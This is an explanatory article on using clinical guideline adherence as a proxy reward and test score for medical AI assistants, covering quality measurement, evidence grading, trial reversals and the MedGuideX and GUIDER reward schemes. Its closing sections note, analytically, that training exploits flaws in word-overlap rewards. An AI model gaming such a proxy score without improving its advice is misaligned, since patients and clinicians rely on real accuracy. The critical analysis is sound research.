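# Guideline adherence as a proxy objective for AI assistants in medicine

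## Guidelines, quality measures and proxy objectives

Guideline adherence is the degree to which medical care, or advice about care, matches what a clinical practice guideline recommends. Researchers have measured it in doctors and hospitals for decades. Developers of medical AI assistants (language models that answer clinical questions from doctors or patients) now use it to test and train their models. It appeals to them because a program can compare an answer with a guideline in seconds, whereas the answer's effect on a patient's health may take years to appear and may never be recorded. Adherence then serves as a proxy objective, a measurable target that developers optimise in place of the real goal, patients' health.

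*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) examined the training data of general medical models and found publications, guidelines, question sets and often real patient records, but almost never a treatment paired with the patient's outcome. The exceptions were smaller, non-language models that learn from sequences of events in electronic health records.

### A recommendation as a rule

*Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defines guidelines as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care". They should draw on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A guideline is therefore a published set of recommendations on how to care for a particular group of patients.

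Heart attacks supply a good example. The American College of Cardiology (ACC), the American Heart Association and three partner societies issued a guideline in 2025 on acute coronary syndromes, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. As ACC (2025) describes it, the document runs from first evaluation to long-term prevention. Its recommendation on aspirin, which Rao (2025), in *2025 Acute Coronary Syndromes Management Guideline*, sets out, carries the top grade both for strength and for quality of evidence. Stripped to its logic, it is a condition and an action:

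> **If** a patient has an acute coronary syndrome and no absolute contraindication to aspirin, **then** they should receive 162–325 mg as early as possible, and 75–100 mg a day after that.

Anyone with the patient's record can check both halves. That makes a score easy to build:

> adherence = (occasions on which the action followed) ÷ (occasions on which the condition held)

A score for whether a recommended action took place is a process measure. The text around the aspirin rule qualifies it. Selected patients may stop aspirin after one to three months to reduce the risk of bleeding, while continuing a second anti-clotting drug. Patients with a reported hypersensitivity to aspirin should, where possible, undergo desensitisation first. A score faithful to the guideline must handle each of these cases separately. The Institute of Medicine meant guidelines to help a clinician and a patient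 decide, not to dictate a "one-size-fits-all approach".

### Structure, process and outcome

The word "process" comes from a 1966 paper by the physician Avedis Donabedian, *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005). The paper divided the quality of care into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and hospital organisation. Process is what clinicians do, from taking a history to choosing and carrying out a treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as death, recovery or restored function.

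Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but listed many reasons why they are awkward to use. An outcome depends on what medicine can achieve as well as on whether the doctor applied it, so a patient with an incurable disease may die despite excellent care. Some outcomes take decades to appear, and a poor outcome does not show where the fault lay. He thought the process of care was a less final test, but that it might be more relevant to "whether medicine is properly practiced".

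*Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* (Lovaglio, 2012) gives four possible explanations for why patients die more often at one hospital than at another: the patients differ, the hospitals collect their data differently, chance is at work, or the care differs. An analyst can attribute the difference to care only after ruling out the other three. Health also depends on nutrition, environment, lifestyle and poverty (*Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care*, 2001), none of which a hospital controls.

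Process measures avoid much of this. McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, chose them for a national survey because clinicians control their own actions most directly and because guidelines already have the same structure. Process measures also need little risk adjustment, the statistical correction for how ill patients were to begin with. To measure aspirin use, for example, an assessor only has to determine which patients were eligible for it and which of those received it.

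The other advantage is sensitivity, and it is larger than one might guess. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) asked how much data it would take to tell apart two hypothetical British hospitals that each admit 450 heart attack patients a year and serve identical populations. Hospital A uses none of four treatments of proven benefit (aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta-blockers and ACE inhibitors), and 30% of its patients die. Hospital B uses the treatments to some extent, and fewer of its patients die.

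| Death rate in hospital B | Data needed if one counts deaths | Data needed if one counts treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | one year | 12 patients per hospital |
| 25% | three years | 27 patients per hospital |
| 29% | 73 years | four months |

This is mostly because the number of patients an analyst needs falls roughly with the square of the gap between the two rates being compared. In the middle row, hospital B gives the treatments to 31% of the patients who should have them and hospital A gives them to none, so the gap in treatment is 31 percentage points. The resulting gap in deaths is only five points.

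Mant and Hicks, however, calculated hospital B's death rate from trial results, assuming that full use of the four treatments would reduce mortality from 30% to 14%. The link between process and outcome is therefore built into their calculation. The table shows that counting treatments is a sensitive way to detect differences in care already known to save lives, but not that any given process saves lives. Mant and Hicks acknowledged this, and added that their method ignores factors such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team. *Assessing the quality of care*, an editorial on their paper, stated that process measures are valuable only where research evidence supports the process, and that much of health care lacks that support.

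### Rewards and Goodhart's law

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine how likely it is to produce any particular answer. To train it on a reward, developers have it answer the same question several times, and a program or a second model gives each answer a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats this over many questions.

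*MedGuideX* (2026) uses guidelines as a proxy objective. It puts them in executable form, as functions that return a recommendation for a given case. The reward checks that the model has set out its reasoning before its answer, and then whether the final answer matches the function's output. It does not use patient outcomes. Before this technology existed, Donabedian knew of a "logic system" of decision rules for judging diagnosis and treatment, which he thought well suited to scoring by computer. He also worried that with more standardisation an assessor might lose the ability to allow for the unforeseen, making assessments more reliable but less valid.

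Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. A score may track a goal quite well before people try to raise it. Once they try, they look for the easiest way to do so, which may not advance the goal.

Influenza vaccination shows how much a quality score can depend on record-keeping. McGlynn and colleagues found the vaccine recorded in the charts of only 15% of their elderly participants, while 85% of the same group reported having had it. Some of those people may have misremembered. But a clinic with similar figures that was ranked on its charts could raise its score several times over by keeping better notes, without giving any more injections or changing anyone's risk of influenza.

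Goodhart's law describes a tendency and has exceptions. When the only way to raise a score is to do what helps patients, pressure to raise it helps them too. Measuring how often doctors prescribe aspirin after a heart attack comes fairly close to this, provided the records are honest and the measure exempts the right patients. AI training differs from a hospital target in a way that seems important, because a doctor chasing a target still sees the patient and may decide not to follow it, while a reward that compares answers with a guideline carries no information about the patient beyond what the guideline and the case description contain.

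### From trial to patient

Aspirin also illustrates the steps from clinical trials to patient outcomes. Trials compare deaths and complications in patients who did and did not take aspirin. A committee turns the results into a recommendation. A developer turns the recommendation into a score and optimises a model against it. The model gives advice, which a clinician or patient follows or ignores, and the patient does better or worse.

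> trials → guideline → score → optimisation → advice → patient

Donabedian thought of medical care as a chain of events, each the end of the one before it and a means to the next. He concluded that someone has to validate the connection between every adjacent pair. He observed that researchers more often skip the links in between, and that the further apart two events are in the chain, the weaker any inference from one to the other.

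Guideline adherence can fail as a proxy even before patients are involved. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned to follow a guideline's sequence of decisions, but their final clinical answers did not necessarily improve. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, the physician Sumant Ranji applies Donabedian's scheme of structure, process and outcome to claims that AI now outperforms doctors. He objects that many of the studies behind these claims score individual processes, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients. He argues that decades of quality improvement in hospitals have shown that doing better on measurable processes need not mean better care.

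### The case for adherence as a target

However, studies have found that patients go without much of the care that guidelines recommend.

McGlynn and colleagues recruited adults in 12 American metropolitan areas between 1998 and 2000, obtained medical records for 6,712 of them, and scored their care on 439 indicators covering 30 conditions and preventive care. Participants had received 54.9% of recommended care, ranging from 78.7% for cataracts to 10.5% for alcohol dependence. Underuse, at 46.3%, was a much bigger problem than care that was not recommended and potentially harmful, at 11.3%.

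Results in Australia were similar a decade later. Runciman, Hunt and colleagues (2012), in *CareTrack*, reviewed the 2009–2010 records of 1,154 adults against 522 indicators and found appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 eligible encounters. Care was appropriate most often for coronary artery disease, at 90%, and again least often for alcohol dependence, at 13%. Clinicians responded appropriately in 5% of 40 encounters with patients whose blood pressure was 180/110 or higher.

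These figures are old and should be cited with their dates. Participation was also low in both studies. The American sample covers 37% of eligible adults, and more than half of the Australian providers refused access to their records. Missing notes probably make care look worse than it was, by up to about ten percentage points in the American study. The agreement between the two studies is not entirely independent, since Runciman and colleagues based their methods on the American study and McGlynn was one of their co-authors. But even if the American figure is raised by ten points, from 55% to 65%, about a third of recommended care was not delivered.

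Some of the recommended care that patients missed saves lives. Only 61% of Americans who were appropriate candidates for aspirin after a heart attack received it, and McGlynn and colleagues cite randomised trials in which aspirin cut deaths from vascular causes by 15%. Together, these figures imply that giving aspirin to every candidate would have prevented roughly 6% of the vascular deaths in that group, with a drug that costs almost nothing. An AI assistant that reliably reminded doctors to give aspirin would be worth having for that reason alone. This is the strongest argument for adherence as a training target, and a much stronger one than convenience.

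The 6% figure depends on the assumption that the patients who went without aspirin would have responded to it as the trial patients did. Reviewers judged these patients suitable for aspirin from their charts, but a doctor may sometimes have known of a reason to withhold it that was never recorded. A chart review cannot show how often that happened.

The same calculation is also impossible for the overall score. McGlynn and colleagues included an indicator if an expert panel gave it a median validity rating of at least 7 out of 9, which is a looser test than a trial that counted deaths. They calculated the overall score by dividing the number of times patients received recommended care by the number of times they were eligible for it. More than half of these opportunities were for preventive care. Recording a patient's smoking status could count as much as giving aspirin during a heart attack,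 so a hospital or an AI model could gain many points on items that do little for patients. How much illness and death resulted from the 45% of recommended care that patients did not receive depends on which recommendations clinicians did not carry out, and for which patients.

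## What is lost when trial evidence becomes a guideline

The recommendation to take aspirin after a heart attack rests on large trials that counted deaths. Many other recommendations have much weaker support, but they look the same once a committee has written them as rules. The usual route from evidence to rule has six steps, each of which discards information that could matter to a particular patient. Researchers run trials, a review team pools the results, reviewers grade how certain the pooled result is, a panel decides what to recommend, a professional society publishes the text, and some years later another panel revises it.

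### From patients to an average effect

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups are otherwise similar and investigators can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment. The result is a difference between two averages. Suppose 10% of untreated patients and 8% of treated patients die. The treatment may have lowered everyone's risk a little, or it may have saved four patients in every hundred and killed two. Investigators cannot tell which from the death rates alone, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

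A review team then combines the trials, usually as a weighted mean in which the more precise trials count for more:

> pooled effect = Σ (wᵢ × effectᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ (standard error of trial i)²

The result of a trial is often a relative effect, such as "a fifth fewer deaths". If that ratio holds for everyone, the treatment saves four lives per hundred among patients with a 20% risk of dying, but only four per thousand among patients with a 2% risk. Side effects may be equally common in both groups, so the benefits can outweigh the harms for the higher-risk patients but not for the others.

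The average also describes only the people enrolled in the trial. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, repeat an earlier review's criticism that reliance on industry funding has produced narrow trials in "highly selected populations", designed to win regulatory approval. Results from such trials may not hold in other patients. For example, guidelines recommended the antidepressant mirtazapine as a first-line drug regardless of age. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, describe a trial of mirtazapine and another common antidepressant, sertraline, in people who had both depression and Alzheimer's disease. With roughly 110 patients in each group, neither drug did better than placebo. The same problem arises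 more generally in patients with several diseases at once.

### Grading the certainty

Many guideline groups use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It sorts the evidence on each outcome into high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Reviewers then mark it down for any of five weaknesses:

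- **risk of bias:** flaws in how investigators ran the studies
- **inconsistency:** studies that disagree with one another
- **indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those the guideline is about
- **imprecision:** too few patients or events to pin the effect down
- **publication bias:** a likelihood that unfavourable results never appeared in print

American and European cardiology guidelines attach two labels to each recommendation. The level of evidence records what kind of study supports it. Level A means several randomised trials, a meta-analysis or, in newer versions, a single large trial. Level B means one randomised trial or non-randomised studies, and level C means expert opinion, case studies or standard practice. The class records how strongly the panel recommends the action. Class I is for something doctors should do, IIa and IIb are for progressively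 less settled cases, and III is for something that does not help and may harm. Some groups combine these labels with GRADE, another grading system. *Clinical practice recommendations on the management of perioperative cardiac arrest*, for example, uses GRADE to assess the evidence and the cardiology labels to present the advice.

The cardiology levels are cruder than GRADE. Level A does not require that the trials counted deaths or enrolled patients like the one in the clinic. *Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) recounts an example from intensive care of a top grade covering too much. A trial in one surgical intensive care unit found that tight control of blood sugar with insulin reduced deaths. In 2007 and 2008, two American societies cited grade A evidence in recommending tight control for critically ill patients generally. In 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial, which enrolled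 surgical and non-surgical patients, found more deaths within 90 days under tight control (about 28% against 25%, according to *Evolving Pandemic Diabetic Nephropathy*).

Three studies have measured how much cardiology advice has even this kind of support. In *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Tricoci, Allen and colleagues (2009) counted the labels in the American guidelines then in force. Fanaroff and colleagues repeated the count ten years later and added the European guidelines. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) published the newest large count in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*.

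| Count | Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricoci and colleagues | 16 American, current in 2008 | 2,711 | 11.6% | 46.0% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues | 26 American, 2008–2018 | 2,930 | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues | 25 European, 2003–2018 | 3,399 | 14.2% | 54.8% |
| Gomes and colleagues | 76 American and European, 2013–2024 | 10,923 | 14.1% | 46.0% |

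The samples overlap, but there is no sign of much improvement. A strong recommendation also doesn't imply strong evidence. In the 2009 count, 37% of class I recommendations rested on level C evidence, which is allowed because "general agreement" is enough for class I. Some topics have almost no trials. *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines* found that one of the 208 recommendations in the 2025 European guideline on heart disease in pregnancy was level A.

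The percentages count recommendations rather than patients, and aspirin after a heart attack is a single recommendation that applies to a great many people. Some level C advice is also so obviously sensible that nobody would run a trial of it. The percentages therefore don't mean that six-sevenths of cardiology is guesswork. But if an adherence score weighted every recommendation equally, about one point in seven would come from advice with level A evidence. The proportion may be lower in other specialties because, as Tricoci and colleagues point out, cardiology has an unusually large number of trials.

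### The panel's judgement

Suppose a drug prevents ten strokes and causes fifteen serious bleeds for every thousand people who take it. A panel that regards a stroke as twice as bad as a bleed will recommend the drug, because ten strokes then count as much as twenty bleeds. A patient who regards them as equally bad should refuse it, based on the same trial data. Tricoci and colleagues point out that a recommendation contains a value judgement about the importance of different risks and benefits, as well as a reading of the evidence. The panel mainly publishes its verdict, and a reader usually cannot tell how many bleeds it treated as equivalent to one stroke.

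Panels also have to decide whether to give advice where evidence is limited. The American cardiology societies do, reasoning that doctors must treat these patients anyway and may need guidance most when trials are lacking. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues advice on screening and prevention, avoids recommendations that evidence does not support. The cardiologists' policy seems reasonable when a doctor sees that the advice is labeled "level C", the lowest grade of evidence, and treats it as a suggestion. It is much less reasonable if the advice is used to score an AI assistant and the score ignores the label.

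The panel may also have skipped earlier steps, such as a systematic literature search. Gomes and colleagues found no declaration of a systematic search in 45 of 47 European guidelines, whereas 27 of 29 American ones described a search. A panel that did not search this way may have worked from the studies its members already knew.

### Blood sugar and the ACCORD trial

In type 2 diabetes, high blood sugar damages small blood vessels in the eyes and kidneys, and patients also have more heart attacks and strokes. Doctors monitor treatment with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. HbA1c is a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value used in place of patient outcomes.

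*The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control* describes how patients with lower HbA1c had fewer complications, and "the lower, the better" became the accepted strategy. The American Diabetes Association set a general target below 7%. The trials reviewed in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm* (2008) gave this strategy weaker support. A British trial followed 5,102 newly diagnosed patients for more than ten years on average, and intensive treatment brought HbA1c to 7.0%, compared with 7.9% under conventional treatment. Heart attacks were 16% less frequent with intensive treatment, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and death rates in the main comparison hardly differed. In a small American trial of 153 veterans, intensive treatment lowered HbA1c by two percentage points, but 24 men in that group had cardiovascular events compared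 with 16 in the other, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) was large enough to test the idea. In *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) randomised 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk to intensive treatment, with a target HbA1c below 6.0%, or standard treatment, with a target of 7.0–7.9%. The patients' mean age was 62 and their median HbA1c was 8.1%. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because more patients in that group were dying.

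| | Intensive treatment | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Median HbA1c at one year | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Patients with a non-fatal heart attack | 186 | 235 |
| Patients with a non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 |
| Deaths from any cause | 257 | 203 |

The death rate was 22% higher with intensive treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 46%, so the size of the harm is quite uncertain. There were 14 deaths per 1,000 patients a year instead of 11, or one extra death for every 333 patients treated for a year. Researchers initially could not attribute the excess deaths to any particular drug, or to low blood sugar shortly before death. Later analyses suggested that patients who began with an HbA1c above 8.5% were more likely to die, according to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*.

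A quality score that counts patients with an HbA1c below 7% would have been better for the intensive group at one year, even though that group had the higher death rate. Judging by the medians, more than half of the intensive group would have passed, compared with fewer than half of the standard group.

ACCORD did not test the 7% target, because its intensive group aimed a full point lower. Two other large trials, ADVANCE and VADT, also failed to show a significant reduction in cardiovascular events but found less damage to small blood vessels (*Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality*). Lowering blood sugar therefore does some of what doctors hoped. The mistake was to assume that lowering this surrogate further would keep bringing benefits, in patients with long-standing disease as well as in the newly diagnosed. After these trials, the American Diabetes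 Association advised doctors to set individual goals based on how long the patient has had diabetes, their life expectancy, other illnesses and risk of low blood sugar (*The Landscape of Diabetic Kidney Disease in the United States*). This advice is better but much harder to score, since an assessor first has to work out what each patient's goal should have been.

### Publication and revision

A published guideline stays the same while the evidence changes. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) assessed 17 American government guidelines by surveying members of the original panels and searching for new evidence. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid and one could not be classified. Half were out of date within 5.8 years. AHRQ (2002), the agency responsible for the guidelines, listed the seven as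 obsolete enough to withdraw, including those on heart failure and unstable angina.

Guideline revision tends to be slower than that. *Updated recommendations* reports a median gap of 7.2 years between versions of nine updated guidelines from NICE, the body that issues guidance for England's health service. Some groups have tried revising "living" guidelines continuously. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* reports that recommendations in these guidelines lasted a median of 739 days during the pandemic.

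When guidelines lag behind the evidence, an AI assistant that follows them can too. Kaul and Khurshid criticise a treatment plan that OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions from published sources, produced for a real patient at the Mayo Clinic. The plan followed 2018 guidelines that relied on a widely available proxy measurement, and it did not use the more precise laboratory results in the patient's record. It also did not indicate that newer sources might support different reasoning.

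An outdated guideline may still contain mostly sound advice, so it helps to track individual recommendations. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked what happened to 619 class I recommendations from 11 American cardiology guidelines in the next edition. Panels had kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and dropped 10.8%. They kept 90.5% of recommendations supported by several randomised trials, 81.0% of those supported by one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. The last figure probably overstates how reliable opinion-based recommendations are, because a recommendation that nobody tests can stay in a guideline indefinitely whether or not it is right.

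### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen. Surgery strains the heart, so it seemed plausible that giving beta-blockers beforehand would prevent heart attacks and deaths. Esposito and colleagues describe what happened next.

In 1999 a Dutch team under Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, a trial of beta-blockers in high-risk patients undergoing vascular surgery, which the team had stopped early after finding what it reported as an overwhelming survival benefit. American safety and quality organisations adopted the practice, and several made it a quality measure. In 2008 POISE reported on more than 8,000 patients having non-cardiac surgery who were randomised to a beta-blocker or placebo. Patients on the drug had fewer non-fatal heart attacks but more strokes, and significantly more of them died. As in ACCORD, an analyst who counted only non-fatal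 heart attacks would have judged the treatment a success.

The European and American guidelines both continued to recommend beta-blockers before surgery, the European one at class I. There was a case for this at the time, because POISE had used a different drug from DECREASE I and the Dutch team was still publishing favourable results, including a survival benefit in intermediate-risk patients. But in September 2012 the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam reported multiple instances of scientific misconduct in the collection, analysis and presentation of data in the DECREASE trials. The next year, a meta-analysis of more than 10,000 randomised patients found that starting beta-blockers before surgery increased deaths. In 2014 the European guideline advised against starting them before low- to intermediate-risk operations.

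In the six years after POISE, any hospital that improved its score by starting more such patients on beta-blockers was probably increasing their risk of death, on the evidence now available. Careful grading might not have prevented this, because a reviewer who checks a trial's design and statistics generally assumes the data are genuine.

### How often trials overturn practice

Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched for similar cases in three leading journals, covering 2003 to 2017 in two and 2011 to 2017 in the third. They called a practice reversed if a randomised trial found it no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care and no systematic review refuted that finding. Of 3,017 randomised trials, 396 (13%) were reversals. Reversals made up 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice, which is a more informative measure. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional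 analysis*, a similar search of cancer journals, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practice, about 13%.

One of the 396 concerned long compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse effects such as skin damage occurred in 5% of those who wore them and 1% of those who did not.

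Neither percentage is an estimate of how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers choose to test practices they doubt and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals; for the rest, reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Still, it is not rare for an established practice to fail when it is seriously tested.

### Rules against unaided judgement

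A guideline with all these faults can still be better than the alternative, which is often a busy doctor relying on memory. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for rules in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer when the facts are the same, while people often don't.

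A doctor who departs from a rule improves on it only if more than half of the departures are right, assuming that errors in either direction do equal harm. Suppose a rule gives the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100, so that only a fifth need a departure. If a doctor departs from it in 30 cases, picked no better than chance, six departures help and 24 do harm, and the number of patients who get the best treatment falls from 80 to 62. Some departures are easy to get right. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema this week, when an observer knows that he has just broken his leg.

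Meehl's evidence for preferring formulas to clinical judgement applies only partly to guidelines. Most of the formulas studied were statistical rules that researchers had fitted to recorded outcomes, and they were used to make predictions, not to choose treatments. A level A recommendation based on trials that counted deaths is reasonably close to such a rule. A level C recommendation is a committee's expert judgement, and Meehl's results give no particular reason to prefer it to the judgement of a doctor who has examined the patient. A guideline can also spread one mistake to many patients. Doctors who rely on their own judgement make different mistakes, some of which affect only a few patients, but a class I recommendation to start beta-blockers before surgery exposed patients to the same mistake wherever doctors followed it.

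## How guidelines become training rewards and test scores for medical AI

To train a model on a guideline, developers must first turn its text into something a program can score. *MedGuideX* describes one way to do this, from the source documents to the final reward, and reports counts of what the developers discarded.

### From documents to functions

The developers started with an open collection of 37,970 guideline documents and kept 841, all from American sources. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supplied 607, and the other 234 came from PubMed, a database of medical literature. When several documents covered the same condition and the same kind of patient, the developers kept the newest. This removed superseded versions but left in old guidelines that had no successor in the collection. The paper's worked example comes from a 2010 statement on exercise and type 2 diabetes.

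A language model then read the documents in pieces and picked out up to two recommendations per piece, from at most four pieces per document, so no guideline could contribute more than eight. For comparison, the 16 American cardiology guidelines in force in 2008 contained about 169 recommendations each.

| Stage | Number left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate recommendations | 4,750 | |
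| Usable recommendations | 3,796 | 827 with no concrete condition and action, 127 near-duplicates |
| Decision trees that passed automated checks | 2,800 | 996 |
| Executable functions | 2,793 | 7 |

About one candidate in six failed because it named no concrete action or did not fit the form "if this condition, then this action". Advice to discuss the options with the patient, or to weigh a risk that the guideline does not quantify, would probably fail for these reasons. Such advice leaves the most for the doctor and patient to decide, so the remaining material makes guidelines look more rule-like than they are.

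Each surviving recommendation becomes a function, Y = f(X). X is a list of facts about a patient, such as whether they are 65 or older, and Y is the action that the guideline prescribes. The aspirin rule would look like this:

> f(acute coronary syndrome: yes; absolute contraindication: no) = give 162–325 mg of aspirin
>
> f(acute coronary syndrome: yes; absolute contraindication: yes) = no aspirin

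The developers created patients by sampling values for X, then ran the function on each one to get the correct answer. They required every branch of a rule to come up and kept cases with no recommended action from dominating. This produced 4,963 questions. A further 5,028 questions change one fact about a patient and ask what the guideline would now recommend. Because every branch is included, a model can get as much practice with a situation that a doctor meets once in a career as with one that a doctor meets every day.

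Automated checks compared each function with the decision tree it came from, so they could miss a mistake in the tree itself. The developers later found one in a rule on collecting urine from children. The guideline calls for a catheter when staff cannot reliably catch a clean sample, but the function could recommend both methods at once. The developers did not estimate how many of the other functions contain errors.

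### A reward of one or zero

The model that learned from these questions was Qwen3.5-9B, an open general-purpose model with about nine billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. It first learned to imitate worked answers to both kinds of question. In the reward stage it answered each of the 4,963 original questions 24 times, and each answer received a score:

> −1 if the answer is not in the required format
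>
> 0 if the format is right but the action differs from the function's output
>
> 1 if the action equals the function's output

The training procedure compares each score with the average for the group. If 18 of the 24 answers match the function, the average is 0.75, and training makes those 18 more likely and the other six less likely. If all 24 match, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Each question includes the function, so the model mainly practises applying a rule to a patient, and gets much less practice recalling the rule from memory.

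The trained model was then evaluated on four tests that were not used in its training. One consists of medical licensing questions, and the other three require a diagnosis.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam questions) | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| MedCaseReasoning (published case reports) | 32.7% | 41.4% |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI (hospital patients with abdominal pain) | 81.6% | 85.2% |
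| ER-Reason (emergency department records) | 25.7% | 28.7% |
| Average | 53.3% | 58.9% |

These gains are real, and they did not come from training on guideline text alone. When the developers trained the same model to reproduce the raw text, its average fell to 48.5%. But scores on a licensing exam and three diagnosis tests are weak evidence of whether the model recommends better treatment.

A separate experiment addressed that question more directly. The developers held some guidelines out of training and had a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write 100 cases from them. Each case had three versions: the original, one with an edit that left the recommended action the same, and one with an edit that changed it. The tested models received the guideline passage along with the patient's details. One of them had trained on the same questions as MedGuideX, but its training answers came from a language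 model that had read the guideline text, not from the functions.

| | Before training | Trained on answers written from the text | MedGuideX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action, all 300 versions | 58.7% | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| Correct action after an edit that changed it | 49% | 54% | 61% |
| Correct both before and after that edit | 35% | 41% | 51% |

More than half of the overall gain came simply from practising on guideline questions, and the functions added the remaining four points. The last row is the most relevant to patients. A guideline is useful because its advice depends on the patient's condition, but in about half of the cases the trained model failed to choose the right action both before and after the condition changed, even when given the relevant passage. A larger model would probably do better. GPT-6.1 Sol supplied the answer key, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors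 in the key.

The action was correct in 68.3% of answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as judge, accepted the written reasoning in only 60.1%, so about one correct action in eight lacked reasoning that supported it. To reward the reasoning too, the developers added a second language model that scored whether it was consistent with the relevant guideline. Average accuracy on the four tests fell from 58.9% to 56.2%.

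### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* gives two reasons why reasoning is hard to reward and proposes a method called GUIDER to address them.

One difficulty is path multiplicity, meaning that several valid sequences of decisions can lead to the same clinical answer. British and Brazilian guidelines, for example, take doctors through different steps before recommending a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. A reward that compares a model's reasoning with only one country's sequence would penalise the model for following the other country's guideline.

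The other is the path–answer gap, where a sequence of decisions follows the guideline but ends at something other than what the question asks for. For example, the sequence may end in a diagnostic test when the question is about treatment, so a model can reason correctly through the guideline and still choose the wrong option.

GUIDER's reward for an answer is

> R = R_ans + λ · R_ans · R_proc

R_ans is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. R_proc measures how closely the model's stated steps resemble plausible guideline steps, and λ sets how much that resemblance counts. The developers used λ = 0.2. With invented values of R_proc, three answers to the same question would score as follows:

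| Answer | R_ans | R_proc | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option, steps close to the guideline | 1 | 0.6 | 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.12 |
| Right option, steps far from the guideline | 1 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.02 |
| Wrong option, steps very close to the guideline | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Reasoning earns credit only when the answer is right, so a model gets no reward for reciting the guideline and then answering wrongly. The first two rows differ by only a tenth of a point, but reasoning can affect training as much as correctness does, because GUIDER draws four answers per question, subtracts their average score and divides by their standard deviation. If two of the four score 1.12 and two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.56, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. If all four are right, with two scoring 1.12 and two scoring 1.02, the average is 1.07 and the standard deviation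 is 0.05, so the adjusted scores are again +1 and −1. Once a model reliably answers a question correctly, training pushes its reasoning to resemble the guideline's steps as strongly as it earlier pushed the model to be right. A flaw in R_proc would then matter a good deal, since training tends to exploit flaws in whatever it optimises.

To calculate R_proc, the model first generates candidate sequences of guideline steps for the case, four in all to account for path multiplicity. Each candidate gets a score for how many steps of an annotated reference sequence it covers. The program then measures how many words the model's own reasoning shares with each candidate and averages the results, giving more weight to candidates with higher scores.

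The word comparison ignores common words and anything of one or two characters, so it treats "no contraindication to aspirin" and "contraindication to aspirin" as identical. It also drops two-digit numbers, so it can't distinguish a kidney function threshold of 30 from one of 60. It also misses equivalent descriptions. "Poor performance status" shares no words with "confined to bed for half the day", although an oncologist might use either for the same patient. The developers acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent steps and suggest matching by meaning instead.

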